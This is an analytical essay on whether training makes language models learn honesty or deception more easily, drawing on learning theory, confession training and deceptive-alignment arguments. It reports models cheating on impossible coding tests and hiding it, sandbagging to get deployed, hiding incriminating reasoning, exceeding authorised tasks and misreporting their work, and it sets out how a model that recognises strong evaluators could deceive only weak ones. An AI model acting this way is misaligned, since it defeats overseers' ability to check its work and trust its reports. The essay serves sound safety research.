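The reply helps with real models only if their training data contains the lower steps. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, argues that human teachers make this likely. His learner receives many labels for each example. For a picture, the simplest labels might record dark regions or curved lines, and higher ones might record leaves or rectangles. Each label is a simple function of the raw input or of labels further down. Daniely proves that a residual network, in which each layer adds its result to what earlier layers computed, can learn every label efficiently when SGD trains it one layer at a time. This works even if the network isn't given information about which labels are the simple ones.

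Daniely explains where the hierarchy comes from using the example of a teacher who labels pictures of cars. The teacher can also point out wheels and windows, which reveals part of how a human brain reaches the answer. He models the brain as a circuit with many layers, where each unit depends on a few units in the layer before. Each extra label, such as "wheels", is modelled as a majority vote of randomly chosen units from one layer. He proves that with enough of these labels for every layer, a learnable hierarchy exists with high probability. This holds even if the circuit computes something like a cryptographic function, which a learner could probably never infer from the final answers alone.

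Daniely also suggests that people did the same for language models by filling the internet with text and pictures, which supply a vast number of labels from the very simple to the very complex. This is a hypothesis. In the theorem, the labels are random votes by units in one brain, and the learner gets every label for every example. Internet text isn't produced that way, and real data sets usually give only one label per example.

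The labels in Daniely's model are fragments of the labeller's computation, so they make the labeller's judgement learnable. Learning that judgement step by step also teaches an AI to answer correctly when people know the truth, but when they don't, as with the merger that no outsider knows about, it teaches the AI to give the outsider's guess. Rich human data could therefore make imitating people's judgement at least as easy to learn in steps as answering honestly.

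A hierarchy can also help without intermediate labels. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, study artificial languages in which a label expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into a few more, and so on for $L$ levels. Each symbol has $m$ possible expansions, each $s$ symbols long. The network is trained only on the final strings and their labels. They prove that a deep network learns the label from about $m^L$ examples, while earlier researchers conjectured that a shallow one needs about $m^{s^L}$. With $m = 4$, $s = 2$ and $L = 4$, the strings are 16 symbols long, $m^L$ is 256 and $m^{s^L}$ is about 4.3 billion.

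The proof uses a network whose layers match the levels of the language, and trains them one at a time. Ren and colleagues also draw a general lesson from it. Layer-by-layer learning works if the final label correlates with the lower-level parts, if that correlation gives each layer a clean signal, and if each layer, by fitting the signal, learns something that later layers can use. They claim that these conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Parity doesn't meet the first condition, because its label correlates with no smaller part of the rule.

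*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, July 2026) shows that networks can learn much steeper staircases, in which each new product combines several products that the network already has. A network can then go from $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ to $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ in one step, and double the length again in the next layer. A product of 1,024 bits takes ten doublings, so eleven layers are enough. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of $d$ can learn such functions efficiently, and that networks of fixed depth, with smooth neurons and limits on their weights, cannot even approximate some of them.

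The July theorem again assumes uniformly random bits and an unusual training method that adjusts a few weights at a time. It also requires every intermediate product to be a term in the target, with a large enough coefficient. All these results still require a signal at every stage. They show how much a network can learn in steps when that signal is present. Whether real data about honesty provide it is an empirical question.

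### Steps towards honesty

A plausible staircase for honesty begins with factual accuracy. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France needs to connect what it knows to what it says. The next step is admitting uncertainty, which also requires tracking how reliable its answers are. After that comes reporting its own errors, which also requires comparing something it said or did earlier with what it now takes to be true. Each step uses the earlier ones and adds one ingredient, roughly as the terms $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ do.

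The scoring determines whether a step towards the intended behaviour raises the learner's reward. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that is 30% sure of its best guess expects 0.3 from guessing and 0 from admitting uncertainty, so training pushes it to bluff. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for admitting uncertainty.

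There is some experimental support for the later steps. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a language model to admit simple factual mistakes when asked. Afterwards it was also much more likely to admit to objectives it had been instructed to pursue and conceal, so practice on an easy form of self-report helped with a harder one. The experiment doesn't show that the harder behaviour is slow to learn without the easier one, which would be needed to establish a staircase in the mathematical sense. But the result fits the picture of steps better than that of parity.

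### When the evaluator misses the last step

The optimist's example can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the intended function is $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, which has leap 1 and is easy to learn from correct labels, but the evaluator can't perceive $x_3$, so the labels contain only the first two terms.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Evaluator's label | Intended value if $x_3 = +1$ | Intended value if $x_3 = -1$ |
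|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In every row, the label is the average of the two intended values. This is the best estimate available to someone who understood the intended function perfectly but had no information about $x_3$. The truncated staircase is therefore a small model of the imitation, which reports what a well-meaning but less informed person would say.

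Let $c_1$, $c_{12}$ and $c_{123}$ be the numbers that the network puts in front of the three products. If it uses no other products, its average squared error is

$$(c_1 - 1)^2 + (c_{12} - 1)^2 + c_{123}^2$$

Training on these labels raises $c_1$ to 1 and then $c_{12}$, but leaves $c_{123}$ at zero. If the network had already learned the third term, training would remove it, because the intended function has an average squared error of 1 on these labels and the truncated one has an error of 0. A more lenient evaluator might give full marks to any answer that is right as far as $x_1$ and $x_2$ go. The two functions would then tie, and the third term would still get no signal. Learning in steps therefore stops at the last term the evaluator can judge, however easy the next one would be to learn.

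Checking a few examples more carefully helps only a little. Suppose investigators discover $x_3$ in a random tenth of the examples and correct those labels. On average the labels now contain $0.1\,x_1x_2x_3$, so the error is lowest at $c_{123} = 0.1$. The network learns the third term at only a tenth of its full strength, because the other nine tenths of the labels still penalise it. In the shortcut experiments every label was correct, so even rare distinguishing cases could eventually teach the network the intended behaviour, but here most of the labels are wrong about $x_3$. The developer would do better to discard the unchecked examples or give them less weight. A network that can tell which examples the investigators have checked could also learn the third term for those alone.

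Gaps lower down are less serious. If the evaluator scores the first and third terms but ignores the second, the labels are $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$, with leap 2, and the formula still gives on the order of $d$ steps, ignoring logarithms. Two missing terms in a row give a leap of 3 and about $d^2$ steps, which is 10,000 for 100 inputs, and three give about a million. Evaluators who can't score every stage of honesty may therefore still be able to teach it, as long as the gaps are short and they can score the final stage. However, Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that standard networks cannot learn a staircase missing its whole lower part when the numbers of missing and remaining terms both grow with the length of the input.

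The model that Li and colleagues trained seems to be an exception to the truncated example, since it admitted to hidden objectives although its training never scored such admissions. A pretrained model may already link admitting a factual error with admitting a hidden objective, whereas the network in the example has learned only from its labels. This difference is a reason to be careful with the example, but not to dismiss it. Li and colleagues could check the confessions because they knew the hidden objectives from the model's instructions, but oversight is hard when no evaluator knows the answer to a question.

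### Whether deception has a staircase too

If honesty can be learned in steps, perhaps deception can too. A model might first learn to flatter careless evaluators, then to mislead attentive ones, and finally to deceive experts. Each step would raise its score and teach it skills it could use in the next. When the shortcut and the core feature were both staircases, Qiu and colleagues' networks learned the lower terms of both together, so a model could make progress towards honesty and deception at the same time.

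According to the "incompetent manipulator" argument, developers can prevent training from producing a skilled manipulator. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and most measured abilities change gradually along the way. A model that manipulates people well must therefore develop from one that manipulates them badly. If clumsy manipulation scores worse than not manipulating, training moves the weights away from it and never reaches skilled manipulation, even if that would score best. Training can probably reach straightforward helpfulness without a similar drop in score along the way.

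Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt at deception succeeds, $g$ the gain over an honest answer when it does, and $c$ the cost when the evaluator notices. Deception beats honesty on average if

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 9$, deception has to succeed more than 90% of the time to produce a gain on average. Suppose a model fools weak evaluators 95% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If only weak evaluators score it, deception gains an average of 0.5 per attempt. If strong evaluators score a random fifth of the cases instead, the overall success rate falls to 78% and deception loses an average of 1.2 per attempt. The developer can therefore create the dip by using strong evaluators in only some cases, provided there are enough of them and the penalty is heavy enough.

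The argument holds only if the model doesn't know who is scoring it and the penalty is in place from the beginning. In the calculation, a model that recognises the strong evaluators can limit its deception to the weak ones and gain 0.4 per case on average. An evaluator who enjoys flattery and doesn't notice it gives a reward instead of a penalty to the clumsiest form of manipulation, which is a first step towards deception. Training a model under gradually better evaluators could be the worst arrangement, because each is only a little harder to fool than the last. The model may then learn deception in steps, much as a graded series of questions helps it learn honesty.

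Even a well-designed penalty may fail if abilities change too fast. Abilities can change continuously, in the mathematical sense, and still change very quickly, and a model with memory can learn a great deal between updates. It would be surprising if a single update turned a poor manipulator into a good one, but several noisy updates could carry the model across a narrow dip in reward.

A more serious objection rests on the difference between what a model can do and what it does. A model can learn human psychology by correcting people's misunderstandings of science, and persuasion by explaining things clearly, both honest tasks that evaluators reward. Suppose the model also plans its actions in order to score well. It may consider deception, estimate its chance of success at 40%, and rightly decide against it. Since it never attempts clumsy manipulation, it is never penalised for it. Meanwhile,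 its skills keep improving through honest tasks, which supply all the lower terms of the staircase to deception and leave only one short step. Once its estimate passes 90%, the model deceives successfully at the first attempt.

But this route assumes a model that already chooses its actions for the sake of reward. It shows how such a model could become a deceiver without first deceiving incompetently, though it doesn't explain how training would produce such a model. On this route, developers could look for a model that considers deception and rejects it only because it expects to get caught. Monitoring its reasoning might catch that stage while its behaviour still looks honest.

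In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton makes a similar argument against deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training to protect a different long-term goal. Wheaton argues that the outcome depends strongly on the order in which a model develops the necessary properties and the amount of training in between. Pretraining usually scores each predicted word independently, so a model gains nothing by doing worse on this word to do better on a later one. If its goals became slightly more long-term, but not enough to make deception worthwhile, they would compete with the immediate task and lower its score. The model's score would therefore have to fall before it could become deceptively aligned. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where planning ahead does raise the score, so a model can develop slightly longer-term goals while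 doing honest work. It also doesn't rule out plain reward-following, since a model can pursue its current score without any long-term goal.

Researchers could directly test whether penalising failed attempts at deception keeps a model from learning to deceive well, using an experiment like the one Cotra proposed for red and purple objects. They would take a model that has the skills to mislead a simulated evaluator, reward it when it succeeds, penalise it heavily when it fails, and predict that it will settle on honest answers even though skilled deception scores higher. Repeating the experiment with models that had learned persuasion from honest tasks would show whether the penalty still works when a model has learned the early skills for deception elsewhere.

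## The view that honesty is the easier behaviour to learn

If honesty is the simplest policy that gives right answers, training doesn't have to build it in stages. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes the hope that honesty is easy to learn before he criticises it. An AI may naturally learn to answer honestly, to the best of its ability, because there may be a simple way to translate its model of the world into ordinary language. The Alignment Newsletter summarised the honest policy as "answer as well as you can". This strikes many people as simpler than modelling the person who asks, since an AI that imitates that person often has to work out the answer too.

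Christiano doubted this because labels contain mistakes and a model may already be able to predict people. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he proposed a way to test it. Developers would take a model that has learned to predict English and French text, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. People would check its answers about grammar and the meanings of words. They would pretend that they couldn't check its answers about tone, and would reward any that sounded plausible. The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. It could tell the truth about all three subjects, or bluff about tone and tell the truth about the other two. Bilingual speakers would then grade the answers about tone.

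Christiano found it plausible that telling the truth about everything would be the "easiest" thing to learn, and put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. He also warned that success might not carry over to harder cases. Honest answers about French, unlike convincing bluffs, resemble text the model saw in pretraining. Honesty would lose that advantage on questions that no human can answer.

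### A second output, rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI later built a training method on a similar idea. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a *confession*, a second output that the model writes after its main answer if prompted by a system message. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

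A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and nothing else, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps whatever the cheating earned and gets a reward for the admission as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. (Boaz Barak also worked on the experiments with small parities.)

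The judge doesn't know in advance whether the model misbehaved. OpenAI points out that if developers had that information, they could penalise the misbehaviour directly. The method instead assumes that honesty is what Barak and colleagues call the "path of least resistance", meaning that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

They explain this with a hard programming task. The model has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating is the best way to score. The confession has different odds. A false denial might fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily support an admission by showing how it got round the tests. Let $h$ be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission and $q$ the chance that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted confession earns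 1 and a rejected one earns 0, honesty scores better when

$$h > q$$

so with $q = 0.5$ the judge only has to accept honest admissions more than half the time.

Extending the example shows why the two rewards have to be separate. Suppose $h = 0.9$, so that a model that has cheated gets an expected confession reward of 0.9 for admitting it and 0.5 for denying it. If the developer cancelled the main reward after every admission, admitting would still bring 0.9, but denying would bring the 0.5 confession reward plus an expected main reward of 0.5 from the cheating, for a total of 1.0, so the model would get more reward by lying.

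The inequality compares only how confessions score, and a higher-scoring policy can still be very hard to learn, as parity shows. But there is some reason to think that training can find honest confessions quickly. The same network writes the answer and the confession, so while confessing it can draw on its internal states from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never wrote out. If those states contain the information that it cheated, the model doesn't have to infer this from outside, as the judge does. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this access helps.

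### Tests on GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to write confessions, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, hallucination and disobedience. Averaged over these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved, so the share of violations it failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in eighteen if the model misbehaved in 80% of cases, but more than one in five if it misbehaved in 20%.

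OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions also worked when the model had produced its main answer without written reasoning, so they don't depend on a readable record of its thoughts.

The most informative experiment used a judge that the model could fool, a weaker model that counted badly. The model had to write texts whose sentences had prescribed lengths, such as a letter alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. During training, it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. In one confession, it reported that it had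 annotated the sentences with word counts but had not met the required lengths.

This is evidence against a crude form of the imitation, in which the model learns to say what the judge would conclude unaided. Such a model would have claimed success, because the false counts fooled the judge. But a weak judge can probably confirm that a sentence is the wrong length once someone points it out, so the experiment doesn't distinguish honesty from a policy of admitting whatever the judge can confirm after being shown the evidence. It also doesn't compare how fast a model learns each policy when the two score equally.

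In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved version of the training and compared the model's confessions before and after. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because even before training it mostly made no false admissions. When it had misbehaved, the model before training admitted some of the time that it had failed an objective, but often said it was unsure. Training made it much more likely to admit the failure plainly.

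Results got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) by warning the model that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model more often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so in order to be deployed. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but an evaluator needs to know the motive, since a wrong answer could also be an innocent mistake.

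An independent reproduction used Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, and a similar word-count task. The experimenter had to ask for the bracketed counts in the prompt because the model didn't learn to add them on its own. Over 100 training steps, the model's confessions became more honest, although most of the bracketed counts remained false. Prompts that pressed the model to look competent did not reverse this, but an explicit order to claim full compliance reduced the rate of honest confessions after failures to around 3%. Telling several models without confession training to number every word before confessing removed most of their incorrect confessions, which supports OpenAI's view that confusion causes them. But a program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the reproduction tested whether a model can learn to confess honestly, not whether it learns honesty rather than deception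 when the judge can be fooled.

### Honesty outside the confession

Models are often less candid when nobody asks them to confess. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 attempts at coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of their 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those 264. A model that cheats this way can truthfully report that all the tests pass, but that report leaves out how it made them pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them.

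These were ordinary reports to a user, so they aren't evidence against confessions. OpenAI would expect a model to hide its shortcuts when the same reward covers both its work and its report on that work. Still, the figures show that not every current training process produces candour by default. The Claude results show that a model can report candidly on these tasks without separate confessions, but we can't tell what caused the difference without knowing how each company trained its models.

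General honesty training can also help. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studies settings in which models make statements they believe to be false. The best remedies it found were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. A prompt would be unlikely to help if the model had no honest behaviour to draw on. But researchers designed these settings so that they could recognise the lies, and oversight is easiest in such cases.

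The learning argument also leaves out the possibility that honesty training makes a model worse at its other work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could in theory do this, because it changes the same weights that the model uses for that work. The paper instead proposes training the honest reporter as a small add-on to the network and switching the add-on off while the model does its main task, so that honesty training can't affect the main answers.

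### Errors that humans would miss

Critics of confessions have objected that an admission is easy to check but a claim that all is well is not. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement so subtly that no human checker would notice. An honest model reports the tampering, while a model that only imitates honesty admits what a careful person would have found and otherwise says that the answer is fine or offers some trivial fault as the worst thing it did. To catch the imitator, the judge has to find the tampering, which is as hard as checking the original answer. The critics argue that in such cases nothing favours honesty beforehand, and that it is not easy to reward or verify.

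Under the inequality for confessions, silence can then score higher than honesty. In one critic's example, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. This gives $q = 0.999$ and $h = 0.95$, so hiding the tampering scores better. Confessing scored better in the programming example because the judge there caught half of the false denials.

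Researchers working on confessions have given several answers. They point out that a model seldom knows exactly what it can get away with, so confessing is often the safer choice. They are looking at ways to give the judge more computing time than the model it judges, and they want to heavily penalise any confession that omits tampering or a difficult judgement call. A model can also learn to raise an issue without knowing how to resolve it. For instance, if it is unclear whether a safety rule requires a refusal, the model can always say so.

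More computing time for the judge would help by lowering $q$. A penalty alone has to be very large when detection is rare. If the judge subtracts $P$ from the score whenever it catches an omission, honesty wins only when

$$0.999 - 0.001P < 0.95$$

which requires $P$ to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward. The judge would also apply the penalty to only about one omission in a thousand, so most training batches would contain no sign of it.

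The critic's suggested bonus for serious and accurate admissions seems to work with a smaller incentive. At $h = 0.95$, slightly more than 5% of the ordinary reward is enough. But if the judge understands only a fifth of the explanations, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward. A model might then gain by inventing misconduct that the judge can't rule out.

Developers could also plant subtle ways to cheat and reward the model for reporting them. These cases would favour honesty over merely passing oversight, even where a judge who didn't know about the planted cheats would notice nothing. The weakness of this method, and of Cotra's staged temptations, is that it depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody has planted the opportunity.

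The OpenAI researchers also hope to make honest confession a reflex that the model can't suppress, much as a model could learn always to put an exclamation mark after a certain word. They concede that a model might get round the reflex by adding misleading material to its own context before confessing, and that they don't yet know how to prevent this. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might confess honestly when asked the questions people think of, but not about things nobody knew to ask about.

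The confession experiments therefore support the view that honesty is easier to learn where the evidence is simple to present and check. They show little about the merger in Christiano's example, which no outsider knows about, or about tampering that a judge would struggle to recognise even after an explanation.

### Whether gradients favour deception

Wheaton takes a different approach and argues that one form of dishonesty, deceptive alignment, is hard to learn. He thinks it requires four properties:

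1. The model pursues goals at all.
2. Its goals extend beyond the current training episode.
3. It understands what its developers want, so that it can play along.
4. It knows that it is in training and how its behaviour affects its future weights.

Gradient descent, Wheaton argues, has no reason to develop the second or the fourth for the sake of deception. A model that cares only about the present gains nothing from knowing that good behaviour now will protect its goals later. A model with long-term goals but no idea that it is in training can't use them to plan a deception. A simple way to write this is to let $a$ measure the model's awareness of its situation and $l$ the reach of its goals, and suppose that the benefit from deception is $D = a\,l$. Then

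$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial a} = l, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial l} = a$$

If both start at zero, both slopes are zero. A product of two bits on its own causes the same difficulty. But honesty needs no such coincidence if the model already understands what the developers want.

This is why the order in which a model acquires concepts and goals matters to Wheaton. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically before it has strong goals, so fine-tuning only has to point its goals at those concepts. The concepts don't have to be perfect. Suppose the model aims to follow ethical norms but misunderstands some of them. It can't pretend to follow the real norms while secretly pursuing its own version, because it doesn't know that they differ. When the misunderstanding lowers its score, training corrects the concept. The danger arises when a model first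 acquires an unrelated long-term goal and only then learns what its developers want.

However, a model can acquire the properties for other reasons. Pretraining text describes how developers train AI systems, and long tasks reward planning. If awareness has already reached 0.8 because it helps with ordinary work, the slope for long-term goals is 0.8, not zero. A pretrained model may therefore acquire the properties together, or so close in time that training has little chance to correct its goals in between. The argument from separate gradients only rules out a route where deception itself has to provide the reward for every step.

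Wheaton thought a model was unlikely to become aware of its situation during pretraining, since most internet text contains nothing that would tell it that it is in training. Current fine-tuned models do show this awareness. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of when it was being evaluated. It also reported, citing OpenAI, that the model could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This does not refute Wheaton's claim about pretraining, because the awareness could have appeared later, and it does not show whether the model had long-term goals. But developers can no longer assume that a fine-tuned model lacks the fourth property.

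Even if deceptive alignment is as unlikely as Wheaton thinks, training could still produce models that tell people what they want to hear instead of being honest. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano expects simple forms of this behaviour to arise much earlier than deceptive alignment, because they need no long-term planning and no understanding of how training works. The argument from four properties doesn't apply to these simple forms.

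### The reports about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or on how it told users about its work. If honesty were easy enough to learn, one might expect better models to report their own actions more faithfully, which this model apparently did not do.

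The reports show that honest self-reporting can get worse from one model to the next, even at a company that had published a method for improving it. This contradicts any version of the optimistic view in which more capable models are reliably more honest.

The published accounts of deceptive behaviour by OpenAI's model are much weaker evidence that dishonesty is easier to learn. They draw on a single *Wall Street Journal* report and give no rates, test names or definition of deceptive behaviour. A false statement by the model could be a deliberate attempt to mislead, an imitation of what users like to hear, or the result of confusion about a long task. It is also unclear from the accounts whether OpenAI had trained the model to write confessions. Even exact rates wouldn't measure how fast training finds honest or dishonest policies, because they describe only the finished model.

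Changes in what training rewarded could also explain the result. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping a model within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. If training rewarded finished tasks more strongly than accurate reports, dishonest reports could have become common even if honest ones were just as easy to learn.

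OpenAI has not yet identified the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will keep the same base model and reward the correct behaviour through further reinforcement learning. This training could make the model's reports honest or teach it to write reports that pass OpenAI's checks, depending on whether those checks can distinguish between the two.

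## Whether honesty has the structure that makes parity hard

Honesty may be a very complicated function of the letters in a question and still be easy for a trained model to learn, because degree depends on what counts as an input. Deleting "not" from "The city of Paris is not in Australia" makes the sentence false, and changing a few letters of a place name might too. But if the model already has an internal feature that marks the sentence as true, it only has to copy that feature to answer honestly.

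### Honesty and deceit in three features

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and has three features, each equal to +1 or −1. Let $t$ be the answer the model takes to be true, $b$ the answer the evaluator believes, and $c$ whether the evaluator will check the answer (+1) or not (−1). The honest policy outputs $t$ and the imitation outputs $b$, so both have degree 1. A more cunning policy tells the truth when someone will check and otherwise repeats what the evaluator believes:

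$$\frac{t(1+c)}{2} + \frac{b(1-c)}{2} \;=\; \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 tc - \tfrac12 bc$$

This has degree 2. In these features, honesty is no harder than plain imitation and simpler than conditional deceit.

But the advantage over conditional deceit is small. The four products have leap 1 because a learner can find $t$ and $b$ separately and then add $c$ to either, so the parity theorems give no reason to expect training to take long to reach this policy. If the evaluator checks every training answer, the policy also behaves exactly like honesty throughout training.

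The result depends on the choice of features. Let $e = tb$, which is +1 when the evaluator is right and −1 when the evaluator is wrong. A network might represent $b$ and $e$ but not $t$, and honesty is then the product $be$.

| Policy | Degree in $t, b, c$ | Degree in $b, e, c$ | Degree in $t, e, c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say $t$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Say $b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Say $t$ if checked, otherwise $b$ | 2 | 3 | 3 |

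So either side can make its favoured policy look simpler by choosing the features. Even in the worst entry for honesty, honesty is only a two-bit parity, which small networks learn easily. The pessimist's analogy holds only if honesty is a parity of many features.

The example's most important assumptions are that $t$ is available as a feature and has the same form in every kind of question. It also assumes that the model has $b$ and $c$, and that a one-word answer needs no translation from the model's concepts into ours. If the model has never worked out whether two companies are about to merge, there is no $t$ to copy, and the honest answer is "I don't know".

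### How many small changes flip the answer

Parity is recognisable because changing any one relevant bit flips the answer, whatever the other bits are. The *sensitivity* of a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone, so a parity of $n$ bits has sensitivity $n$ at every input. When the three features $t$, $b$ and $c$ are random bits, honesty and plain imitation have an average sensitivity of 1. Conditional deceit has an average of 1.5, because flipping any one of the three changes the output half the time.

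A function can be highly sensitive at one input without resembling parity. Suppose a diamond is safe exactly when five conditions all hold. When they do, breaking any one of them makes "the diamond is safe" false, so the sensitivity there is 5. But once one has failed, breaking another doesn't make the claim true again. Over all 32 combinations, the average sensitivity is only about 0.3, and each condition alone gives some information about whether the claim is true. Many of the claims we want a model to report honestly seem to have this form.

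Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured something similar in real text. Flipping arbitrary letters would produce nonsense, so they had a language model replace words and phrases with plausible alternatives. They then estimated how many separate parts of a text could each change the label, giving more weight to parts whose likely replacements change it often. The film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, while "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88. In the first review, the surrounding praise makes the likely replacements for an adjective positive too, so the label rarely changes.

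Tasks that require reasoning scored higher. In one example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that he worked there, and any one of five changes to the passage or the conclusion breaks the implication. This looks more like the five conditions for the diamond than like parity, because making two of the changes together doesn't restore the implication.

Across the tasks, the higher the sensitivity, the less simple models improved on always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for a small recurrent network, but −0.05 for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies features from which a low-sensitivity rule can compute the answer, so a task that is complicated in terms of words can be simple in terms of those features. Pretraining didn't remove the effect of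 sensitivity entirely, since RoBERTa still made more mistakes on the more sensitive film reviews. None of the 15 tasks required a model to report honestly on its own beliefs or actions, so the sensitivity of honesty itself remains unmeasured.

### The preference for low sensitivity

If training favours low-sensitivity functions, it should slightly favour honesty over conditional deceit. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers learn functions of increasing sensitivity as training goes on. Once they fit the training data almost perfectly, the functions they have learned are still less sensitive than those learned by LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

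*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a version of this bias holds for transformers with random weights. On sufficiently long inputs, such a transformer always has some strings where flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. The paper argues that training is therefore very unlikely to reach functions without such strings. One example is FIRST, which returns the first bit of a string. Its degree and average sensitivity are both only 1, but flipping the first bit always changes the output, so the paper predicts that transformers effectively can't learn it.

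This means a low-degree rule may not be easy to learn. Copying $t$ is also a degree-1 rule, and it could be hard to learn if the model had to pick out one relevant position in a very long input. This is less of a concern if the model has already computed $t$ at the point where it writes its answer.

Noise strengthens the preference for simple rules. If each of a model's features is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a single feature has a correlation of 0.9 with its true value. The product of ten features has a correlation of only $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, with the true product. In experiments on noisy inputs, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that transformers' bias towards simple functions can keep them from learning the correct one. A model with unreliable internal features might similarly learn a rough rule about honesty when the correct one is complicated.

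However, according to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), this preference depends on how the network is designed, especially on its activation function, which determines how each neuron responds to its inputs. The preference also favours neither honesty nor plain imitation when both simply copy one feature.

### Whether truth is a single feature

Researchers look for such features with *linear probes*, which use a weighted sum of the network's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true. A probe is therefore a degree-1 function of the activations, and a successful one shows that the network has made the label easy to read. Many studies report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks them the wrong way round.

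In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions in the activations of language models that separate true statements from false ones, even on topics absent from the probe's training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks their results by measuring how well the wording alone predicts the labels. In one test, probes trained on statements about cities and the negations of those statements classified negated statements about Spanish translations. Their accuracies were 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2, while a predictor given only the wording scored 0.50.

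But when probes trained on "larger than" were tested on "smaller than", accuracy was 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one. The smaller model's probe was wrong almost every time, so it had presumably learned something closer to the order of the two numbers than to truth.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how a truth feature could arise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two predicts the following text better. Their one-layer transformer memorised individual facts within a few steps but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. If this also happens in large models, pretraining could produce $t$ before anyone rewards honesty. However, the mechanism works best where text is reliable, and it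 might produce a feature closer to $b$ on questions that nearly all writers get wrong.

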